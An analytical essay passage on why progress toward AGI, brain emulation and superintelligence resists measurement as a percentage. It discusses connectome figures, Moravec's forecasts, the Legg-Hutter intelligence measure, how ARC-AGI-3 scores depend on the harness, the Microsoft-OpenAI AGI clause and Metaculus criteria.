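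Researchers later gave some of the tasks to children aged six to ten. The children did about as well as the best programs at simple navigation and much better at detours and hidden objects. In 2024, another team connected general language models to the arena. Without special training, the models completed some of the tasks but did worse than the children. Those models are now two years old, so we can't infer from this result how well GPT-6 Astra would do. Since these studies compared machines with children, none established what score a rat would get.

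Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has said for years that the best AI systems are less intelligent than a house cat, and he has said the same of rats. A cat understands the physical world, remembers what happens to it, and can plan and reason to some extent. LeCun argues that language models lack these abilities, or have only poor versions of them, because text contains too little information about how the world works. He thinks AI will need to match a cat or a rat before it can match a person.

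One reply is that no cat can translate a contract or prove a theorem. LeCun would say that this only shows how misleading language skills are, but it does weaken his ordering. If machines can exceed people at mathematics while falling short of a rat at climbing a shelf, animal level and human level are different profiles of ability, and a system can match parts of the human one before it has matched the animal one.

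Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that AI can plan in unfamiliar situations, at least in simple games. LeCun still has a good case on lasting memory, because what Astra learned in those games disappeared when the session ended, while a rat remembers a maze the next day. He also has a good case on physical skill, because robots are still slow and unreliable in unfamiliar kitchens, though they have begun to succeed at household jobs that no rat could do.

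### Which parts of an emulation have a percentage

Researchers know roughly how many neurons each species has, so they can easily measure progress on two ingredients of an emulation by calculating what share of the neurons they have mapped and what share they have recorded at the same time. The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Share mapped | Share recorded at once |
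|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | 100% | About 50% |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | 100% | About 1% |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% | 1–2% |
| Human | About 86 billion | Under 0.0001% | About 0% |

These are proper progress fractions because each has a true zero, a countable unit and an end point. Researchers still have to agree on what counts as a mapped or recorded neuron, though. In the human sample, for example, they had identified about 16,000 cells but fully checked the tracing of only 104.

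The recording percentages also leave out speed. The best zebrafish recordings capture 70–80% of the neurons but take only about one measurement per second, while many neurons fire much faster than that. Zanichelli and colleagues also multiply the number of neurons by the number of measurements per second, up to a limit of 200. By that measure, the 80% becomes

$$0.8 \times \frac{1}{200} = 0.4\%$$

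For the mouse, the record, about one million neurons at 20 measurements per second, falls from 1.4% to 0.14%. The two figures measure different things, and neither accounts for how short the recordings are.

The share of neurons mapped doesn't measure the remaining work either, because better methods can make the rest much cheaper to map without researchers having to map many more neurons first. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that checking the tracing alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks new ways of enlarging tissue, labelling neurons and correcting errors could produce the map in about five years for $100 million.

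The average of the two columns is a poor measure of progress toward an emulation. It would put the worm at 75% and the fly at about 50%. But it would also have put the worm at about 50% in 1986, when its map was finished and almost none of its neurons had been recorded. According to Schons, there still wasn't a single computer model of a worm in 2005.

The average treats a map as a substitute for recordings, but an emulation needs both. The wiring shows which neurons can influence each other, and the recordings show what the neurons do. If researchers mapped every connection in a rat's brain and recorded nothing, the average would be 50%, and they would still have to guess how the neurons respond. They may eventually learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, in which case they would need far fewer recordings, and much less work would remain at the same 50%.

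An average would also have to include everything else an emulation needs, and nobody has a complete list. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details are necessary. Candidates include neuromodulators, direct electrical links between cells, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. If glia are essential, they belong in the average with a value close to zero, but if they aren't, including them would make progress look worse than it is.

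*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli et al., 2025) rates existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, such as wiring, plasticity and behaviour. A three-page summary of the report says that the 12 leading simulations do well on wiring but have had few tests of their behaviour. The ratings are ordinal, so adding them up and dividing by 30 would not measure how close a model is to completion. Moving from random connections to simple statistical rules earns one point for wiring, and so does moving from complex statistical rules to a complete, verified map. For a mouse, the first step could take a modeller an afternoon, while the second would take years and cost at least $100 million.

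## Comparing a rat brain, a human emulation, AGI and superintelligence

If researchers finished an accurate emulation of a rat's brain, calling it a known fraction of the way to a human emulation would assume that the two goals lie on one line. Expecting AI to reach the level of a rat, then a person and then something greater makes the same kind of assumption. The two emulations should be the easiest pair to place on such a line, because they are the same kind of thing.

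### From a rat to a human

The obvious measure is the number of neurons. A rat has about 210 million and a person about 86 billion, so a rat is 0.24% of the way to a human brain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) argues that nobody can properly justify the human figure and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. Across that range, the percentage only varies from 0.21% to 0.34%.

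Counting in doublings moves it much further. If we start from the worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, the fraction is

$$\frac{\log(210{,}000{,}000/302)}{\log(86{,}000{,}000{,}000/302)} \approx 69\%$$

Starting from a fruit fly gives 55%, and starting from a single neuron gives 76%.

The next table adds other measures. The figures for the cortex and for scan data come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and those for processors, costs and dates come from Schons. Most of the figures are for a mouse. A rat has about three times as many neurons, so its figures would probably be somewhat higher.

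| Measure | Rodent | Human | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 210 million (rat) | 86 billion | 0.24% |
| Neurons, in doublings from a worm | 19.4 (rat) | 28.1 | 69% |
| Neurons in the cortex | 8.6 million (mouse) | 16 billion | 0.05% |
| Data from a scan at 10 nanometres | 1 exabyte (mouse) | 2–2.8 zettabytes | 0.04–0.05% |
| Graphics processors for a simple simulation | 20 (mouse) | 20,000 | 0.1% |
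| Cost of the first wiring map | Low hundreds of millions of dollars (mouse) | About $100 billion | 0.1–0.3% |
| Cost of the first emulation | About $1 billion (mouse) | Tens of billions of dollars | 1–5% |
| Date of the first emulation, counted from 2026 | 2030s (mouse) | Late 2040s | About 40% |

The cost estimates for the wiring maps depend on software taking over nearly all the checking. Schons says his emulation estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in cost, and in timing by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human.

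Budgets are an even less reliable guide because they measure what a funder might be willing to spend. Zanichelli and colleagues use $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human as the thresholds at which someone might pay for a complete wiring map, which would make the fraction 1%. A similar chart in Schons's essay puts the human threshold at $1 billion or $10 billion, which would make the fraction 100% or 10%.

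Evolutionary time puts a rat closer to a human than any other measure does. Rats, worms and humans have all been evolving for equally long, so by this measure a living rat is 100% of the way to a human, and so is a living worm. Counting only the time before the rat and human lineages separated gives 85%, if nervous systems are roughly 600 million years old and the separation happened roughly 90 million years ago. But that figure applies to the common ancestor of rats and humans, not to a living rat.

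The neuron count has a similar problem with elephants. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, so by this measure an elephant emulation would be 299% of the way to a human one. However, 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Outside the cerebellum, the elephant has a little over a third as many neurons as a person.

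Money spent mapping a mouse brain's wiring covers none of the cost of mapping a human's, except for the microscopes and software that researchers can reuse. The mouse map is therefore not part of the human map in the way that the first kilometres of a road trip are part of the whole trip.

### Would a rat emulation solve most of the science?

The better argument for counting a rat emulation as a large step is that researchers could reuse what they learned. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow single neurons only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Nobody has a realistic way to record every neuron in an active mammal brain, so researchers will have to use the structure and chemistry of most neurons to predict what they do. Zanichelli and colleagues call the mouse the critical test case for whether this is possible.

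An accurate rat emulation would pass much the same test. The method should then carry over to human tissue, because almost all the structures and cell types found in mice also occur in primates, according to *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*. The remaining work would mainly be buying more microscopes, storage and processors. On this view, a rat emulation could account for 1% of the spending and most of the discoveries needed for a human one.

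The objection is that a human brain isn't a large rat brain. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* explains that the number of neurons scales differently with brain size in rodents and primates, and that primates pack more neurons into the same volume. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that the human brain follows the primate scaling rules and stands out only in its total number of neurons. A monkey brain would therefore be a better model to scale up. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study in which macaque neurons received two to five times fewer connections than mouse neurons. They also point out that people rely heavily on vision, while a mouse's eyesight is poor enough to count as legal blindness in a person.

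Researchers would also find it harder to correct mistakes in a human model. In a rodent, they can switch chosen neurons on and off and compare the result with the model's prediction. Doing this to single neurons in a living person is neither ethical nor practical. The best probes record up to about 100 human neurons at once from a single insertion, usually for 10 to 20 minutes during brain surgery. If the mistake involved an ability rats lack, such as language, no experiment on a rat would reveal it.

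A rat emulation would settle whether anyone can infer a mammal's brain activity from its anatomy, which is probably the largest open question in the field. That supports calling the emulation an important milestone, but it doesn't support a percentage, because "most of the science" has no unit and nobody can count the problems that a human brain would add.

### Copying a brain and matching an ability

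A human emulation and AGI are different goals, because researchers would judge an emulation by comparing it with a brain, and AGI by what it can do. Schons compares AI with an aeroplane, which flies with jet engines and a metal frame instead of flapping wings.

An accurate emulation of a well-educated adult might meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. But Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation wouldn't have any one person's memories, so it might know no history or mathematics until somebody taught it. If each of the 20,000 graphics processors cost $2 an hour to rent, the emulation would also cost $40,000 an hour. That would be too expensive to count as high-level machine intelligence, which has to be cheaper than human workers.

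Either human emulation or human-level AI could come first. The Allen Institute reports that human emulation is probably a few decades away. Schons estimates the late 2040s, but that could become the 2090s if his largest error applies. The median dates for human-level AI in recent surveys range from 2042 to 2050. Schons doubts that AI will speed up emulation as much as it speeds up other research, because many of the slow steps in emulation depend on chemistry and handling tissue.

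The history of AI so far suggests that the routes to the two goals differ, since developers built language models without first building the equivalent of a rat.

### Moravec's ladder

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, long defended the opposite picture, in which machines progress from the abilities of simple animals to those of people as computers get faster. He set out one version around 2008 in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*. He started with the retina, which detects edges and movement in about a million small patches of an image, ten times a second in each. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so doing the retina's job takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). A human brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuits,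 so he estimated that matching it would take 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.

| Rung | MIPS | What the robot would do | Moravec's date | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 20,000 | Vacuum, dust, deliver packages, take out the rubbish | 2010 | Missed; still unreliable in unfamiliar homes |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Improve through reward and punishment | None | Robots can learn this way, within limits |
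| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearse in simulations and imitate people | None | Some robots train in virtual homes |
| Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly, then outperform people at everything | 2040 | Much abstract reasoning has arrived, mostly without a robot |

Moravec did better at forecasting hardware. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the human brain in the 2020s. A single top-end graphics processor can now do about 100 trillion operations a second, roughly his estimate for the human brain, but such chips are not cheap.

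Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple emulation of a mouse brain needs about 100 trillion operations a second. The same chip therefore matches a human brain by Moravec's estimate but a mouse brain by theirs. The two estimates are compatible because Moravec estimated what efficient software would need to do the brain's job, whereas an emulation has to keep track of every neuron.

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain also rose. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls first estimating one trillion operations a second in the 1970s, by comparing switching in brains and in circuits. In the mid-1980s he extrapolated from the retina by neuron count and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he extrapolated by volume and got 100 trillion. A computer that did a trillion operations a second would have been 100% of the way there by his first estimate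 and 1% by his last. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. If McCarthy was right, none of these percentages measured the remaining work.

The predicted order of the rungs proved less accurate than the hardware dates. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), chess computers reached world-champion level with about 1/30 of a human brain's processing power, or about 3.3 million MIPS. That is not far below a monkey's processing power, but a chess computer can't do what a monkey does. Moravec thought the result supported his scale because Garry Kasparov, the champion, could plausibly apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that share independently.

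Moravec stated what would count against his view. If faster computers weren't enough, he wrote, we would someday find skills that robots still lacked even with enough computing power to match a whole brain. Robots working in an unfamiliar kitchen arguably fit that description today. He could reply that software takes time to catch up and that household robots are improving. He also knew that calculation was easier for computers than recognition. But he expected general reasoning to come from adding reasoning programs to robots that already had an animal's practical skills, whereas language models acquired much of that reasoning without those skills.

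### When one system is ahead of another

If abilities can arrive in any order, we need a rule for saying that one system is ahead of another. The strictest rule compares them ability by ability. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of systems $A$ and $B$ on ability $i$. Then

$$A \succeq B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i$$

and $A$ is strictly ahead if it also scores higher on at least one ability. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on the AGI Score's ten abilities. A rat and a language model are unranked, because the rat is better at climbing a shelf and the language model is better at translating a contract.

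Even a person isn't ahead of a rat by this rule, since rats have a better sense of smell. *Mixed Signals* similarly warns that we can't meaningfully call humans "more evolved" or uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals.

Unranked pairs are common when systems have different strengths. If two systems' scores on ten abilities were unrelated, with no ties, the chance that one of them scored higher on all ten would be $2/2^{10}$, or about 0.2%. Successive models from one company are much more likely to be ranked, because each one usually keeps most of its predecessor's strengths.

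When two systems are unranked, there is also no single distance between them. We can state how far the rat leads in climbing and the language model in translation, but the partial order doesn't define how many units of climbing equal one unit of translation.

The standard reply is that a purpose supplies the exchange rate. Imagine scores on which a person gets 100 for both physical skill and language. A rat gets 90 and 0, and a language model gets 10 and 90. If physical skill has weight $w$ and language has the rest, then

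$$\text{rat} = 90w, \qquad \text{language model} = 10w + 90(1-w)$$

For office work, with $w = 0.2$, the rat scores 18 and the language model 74. For searching a collapsed building, with $w = 0.8$, the rat scores 72 and the language model 26. They tie when $w$ is about 0.53. Once the purpose is fixed, both systems can be ranked on a single scale, and someone choosing a tool for a job should weight abilities this way.

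The line applies only to that job. "72% of the way to a person at searching rubble" doesn't measure performance at office work, and a different rescue team might choose $w = 0.6$ and get 54%. Adding the scores also brings back the problem of compensability if the job requires both skills. The reply is weakest for AGI, because a general system is supposed to serve purposes that nobody has listed yet, and picking one set of weights means deciding in advance which purposes count.

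### Superintelligence as an end point

Superintelligence and AGI are easier to rank, since a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains must be ahead of one that only matches them in nearly all. But how far apart they are is still unclear, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "greatly exceeds" has no sharp threshold. A system that did research 1% faster than the best human team wouldn't qualify, and one that did it a million times faster would, but there is no obvious point in between where a system starts to qualify.

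Suppose we measure only speed, and a system works at twice human speed. If superintelligence means ten times human speed, the system has covered $(2-1)/(10-1)$, or 11%, of the distance from human level. If it means 1,000 times, the fraction is 0.1%. If we count doublings of speed instead, the figures are 30% and 10%. None of these percentages can be calculated until someone chooses the speed that counts as superintelligence.

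The definition of superintelligence doesn't set an upper limit either, so a system could greatly exceed people and still be far below a later system. Some individual domains do have limits. Two careful adults always draw at noughts and crosses, for example, so no intellect could greatly exceed them at it. The word "virtually" in the definition has to exclude such games, along with anything else that people already do almost perfectly.

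The AGI Score can't distinguish AGI from superintelligence, because it stops at 100%. A system that matched a well-educated adult on every test and one that far surpassed every scientist alive would get the same score.

### A scale with a defined maximum

One formal measure of intelligence has a maximum. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns their verbal definition of intelligence into a formula. An agent, which could be a program or a person, takes actions in an environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the rewards add up to at most 1.

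In one example game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Almost any game or problem can take this form.

Legg and Hutter then add up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

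Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1 either. The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier.

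This seems to supply what superintelligence lacks. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that researchers can choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. With random behaviour as the start and AIXI as the end, a progress fraction exists on paper:

$$\frac{\Upsilon(\text{now}) - \tfrac12}{\Upsilon(\text{AIXI}) - \tfrac12}$$

Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, however. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to check every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all the ones that do. The measure also covers infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can get closer and closer to the answer, but we can never tell how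 close it is.

The weights, which follow Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations should be preferred, are also controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Two agents could differ enormously on complicated problems and still have nearly the same score.

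A more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. In theory, the language is set by a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes every $K(\mu)$ by at most a fixed number of bits, since one machine can run a translator for the other. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on $K$, so a difference of 100 bits can change the weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

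Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage this can do. Take any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "always press left". Imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule, but pays nothing ever again after the first disobedience. Then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short description, so that it gets most of the weight. In their proof, an agent that disobeys can expect a future reward of at most

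$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a number they can make as small as they like. Disobeying is therefore worthwhile only when obedience promises almost nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that expects more than 0.01 from pressing left should keep pressing left, because anything else would earn it at most 0.0099.

So on this machine, an agent that always presses left scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable way of behaving can score arbitrarily close to the maximum for some choice of machine, and that AIXI built for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". In another of their constructions, for agents with a finite lifetime, every agent gets the same score, so the progress fraction would be 0/0.

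To exclude such contrived machines, we need a principled account of which machines are natural. A defender can say that nobody would choose the contrived ones, and Leike and Hutter call one of them unnatural, but they wrote in 2015 that no answer to the question of which machines are natural was in sight. Researchers could still agree on a machine by convention, just as they could agree on a definition of AGI.

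Even then, the top of the scale would be AIXI, which no real computer can run. Superintelligence would begin at whatever lower score people decided was *greatly* above a human's, and nobody knows what a human would score.

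## What a completion criterion has to specify

Legg and Hutter's scale has a maximum, but nobody has decided what score is high enough. Every learner driver can find out what counts as passing a driving test, even though the test involves no theory of good driving. In Britain, a candidate drives on public roads for about 40 minutes beside an examiner and passes with up to 15 minor faults and no serious ones. A criterion for AGI, or for an emulated rat brain, would have to settle at least nine such points, and changing any one of them can turn a pass into a fail.

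### Nine points to settle

Suppose a developer claims that its AI system keeps a small firm's accounts as well as a human bookkeeper, and testers try the system on 20 tasks.

1. The set of tasks. If all 20 tasks are ledgers and invoices, the system passes them all. If one task is to phone a supplier about a missing receipt, and the system can't make phone calls, it fails that task.
2. Whether the system must pass all of the tasks, most of them or a sample. With 19 passes out of 20, it meets a rule of "most" and fails a rule of "all". If the testers save time by drawing five tasks at random, they miss the phone call in 75% of draws, so the system will probably pass all five.
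3. The human comparison group. A system that gets 2% of entries wrong is better than a trainee who gets 3% wrong and worse than an experienced bookkeeper who gets 1% wrong.
4. The success rate. Claude Mythos Preview could do 16-hour software tasks half the time, but only about 4-hour tasks 80% of the time. It therefore passes a test of "a day's work" at 50% success and fails the same test at 80%.
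5. The limits on cost, time and tools. A system that matches the bookkeeper's accuracy at three times the bookkeeper's pay passes if cost doesn't matter and fails if it has to be cheaper.
6. Where the system ends. If the developer's staff quietly correct the accounts each evening, the product as sold may pass while the software alone fails.
7. Whether feasibility or actual use counts. Suppose the law requires a qualified person to prepare the accounts. The system could do the work, but no firm uses it, so it passes a test of feasibility and fails one based on employment figures.
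8. Who judges. The owner of the firm may be happy with accounts that a tax inspector would reject.
9. What happens if the test proves faulty. If the pass mark is 90% and the answer key is wrong on 12% of the questions, a flawless system scores 88% and fails. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath show that this is a practical concern.

The comparison group can be hard to pin down even when testers describe it carefully. For its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. On a level that most people failed, the baseline would come from an able minority, and a machine could do worse than the baseline but better than most of the people who tried.

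Whether a system meets the criterion can also depend on the cost limit, as ARC Prize's payments to these people show. Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test. Astra would therefore fail a criterion that required it to cost less than people. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity a human brain would use costs about 0.067 cents per game.

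### One model, two scores

What counted as part of the system made the largest difference to Astra's result. ARC Prize published two scores for the model on the same set of games on the same day: 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. A harness is the software around a model, which here shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can still use.

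ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the only reasoning a model can carry from one move to the next is what it chooses to write in its notes. Astra wrote very compact notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording object positions, the rules it had worked out and the moves it was planning.

The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of long conversations so the model can keep using it.

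| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

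The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Even with no extra reasoning, it did better with the adapter than it did with the Standard harness at maximum effort, so the harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra was also cheaper to run with the adapter, probably because it didn't have to work things out again. On the games it solved in both set-ups, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter.

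OpenAI had seen the effect before Astra's launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes applying the same two features to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

The same model would therefore pass a criterion of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and fail it with the other. There is a reasonable case for each harness. People keep their train of thought between moves, and nobody would test a person by erasing everything they hadn't written down. ARC Prize, however, wants to compare companies under identical conditions and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. A general system arguably ought to manage its own memory. But even the Standard harness doesn't test people and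 models under the same conditions, because it lets the model keep written notes and the human participants had no scratch pad.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The same description fits many products that companies sell as "an AI".

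People tend to leave out the harness when they repeat a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web, which admits it made the same comparison, points out that the 7.8% came from a different harness, the Standard one. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

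### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a strong financial reason to write a usable criterion for AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and a clause in their agreement would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

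The 2019 contract later became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes the contract's definition, which is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's Charter and leaves the same uncertainty about what "most" means. That uncertainty does little harm in a mission statement, but in a contract each side could have argued for the reading that paid it more.

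The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a December 2024 report by The Information that the companies later agreed, in 2023, that the systems also had to generate maximum returns of about $100 billion for early investors. Neither company has published that agreement, so the figure rests on documents that OpenAI gave to investors and that The Information saw.

In the wording that Willison quotes, the systems needed only "the ability to generate" the specified profits. Accountants can add up profits already earned, but nobody can audit an ability to earn them in the future, so the companies could have agreed on every figure in the accounts and still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

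The threshold is also a poor test of general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, without having built AGI. An AGI might also earn its owner very little if competitors gave away equally good ones. The threshold does make sense as a financial guarantee, because it would have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI and cutting off its investors before they had received their returns.

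On 28 October 2025, the companies changed the judge. OpenAI (2025) announced that once it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. A good deal depended on the result:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
- The revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
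- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 in any case, including models built after AGI.

Since OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, an outside panel was a clear improvement. But the announcement left most of the nine points open. It gave no tasks, comparison group or success rate, and it didn't explain who would appoint the panel or how the members would vote. The panel also had a role only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to announce it.

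In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that the companies had changed their agreement again. Under the new terms, OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The April announcement doesn't mention AGI.

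Willison infers that the clause no longer applies, and Greg Brockman's September remark that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract supports this. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the public documents don't show why the companies changed the terms or whether the panel still has any function. The payments now depend on a date and a cap, which the companies can check without agreeing on what intelligence is.

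### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, needs criteria it can apply because it scores forecasters by what happens. Since 2020 it has asked when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI" and the first "general AI system". Each question has four conditions that a single "unified" system must meet, so a bundle of separate programs, one for each condition, doesn't count.

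| Question | Condition | Precision | How it has aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | Depends on the rules of one contest | Badly; the contest last ran in 2019 |
| Weakly general AI | Score 90% on common-sense questions about ambiguous sentences | Exact | Badly; language models have become good at them |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Exact score, but the limit on training is hard to check | Badly |
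| Weakly general AI | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Exact | Fairly well |
| General AI system | Pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and sound | Metaculus judges whether the test is good enough | Well |
| General AI system | Assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions | Somebody must decide what is satisfactory | Well |
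| General AI system | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a 57-subject exam, and 90% on average | Exact | Badly; the answer key has errors |
| General AI system | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Exact | Badly; the problems come from public websites |

Most of the conditions with exact numbers have become less useful, while those that need a human judge have held up better. The limit of ten SAT exams was a sensible precaution in 2020, when researchers could still imagine training a system on a known collection of texts. Developers now train models on a large part of the public internet, which contains many practice exams, so a model that does very well at the mathematics may fail this condition because of its training data. The video game has a milder version of this problem, because a language model has probably been trained on guides to all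 24 rooms and would be following them as much as exploring.

The MMLU condition requires 75% in *every* subject, so a system that knew virology perfectly could fail because its correct answers were marked wrong. When researchers re-examined a sample of the exam's virology questions in 2024, they found errors in 57% of them, including wrong answers in the key.

The questions also differ in how well they test for general intelligence. A system could meet all four conditions for weakly general AI and still forget everything at the end of each session. The two-hour Turing test is better, because judges can ask about anything and are trying to expose the machine. But it rewards imitation. Proving a hard theorem in ten seconds would reveal that a system wasn't human, so a machine far more able than people would have to hide its ability. It would also have to lie about being human, so an honest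 machine would fail. Assembling the model Ferrari requires physical skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out of AGI.

Somebody also has to carry out the tests. If no company enters a chatbot in an old-fashioned Turing test or trains it on a 1984 video game, the forecasting question will be settled later than the ability appears. A forecaster who understands this should give a later date than the one they expect for the ability itself, so anyone who quotes that date as "when AGI arrives" will be slightly wrong.

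### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones has proposed a way to check whether a definition of AGI is fit for public verdicts, before anyone applies it to a machine. A definition gets a mark of high, partial or low on each of five criteria:

- whether competent people could test it and agree on the result
- whether it requires breadth, with the range of tasks fixed before anyone sees the results
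- whether it states if the system must act autonomously
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as which humans
- whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time

A definition is marked only on whether it specifies explicitly if autonomy is required. One that requires autonomy and one that accepts answers to prompts as sufficient can both get a high mark, because a judge can apply either. A definition that doesn't specify this gets a low mark.

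| Definition | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy stated | Comparison stated | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does better than humans on cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficient learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

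Aguilera Briones wrote the definition in the top row by combining common claims, so it is not one organisation's text. The marks are ordinal, and he refuses to add them up. The bottom two definitions have identical marks even though they measure different things, so the marks show how easily someone could judge a system by a definition, not whether the definition is right.

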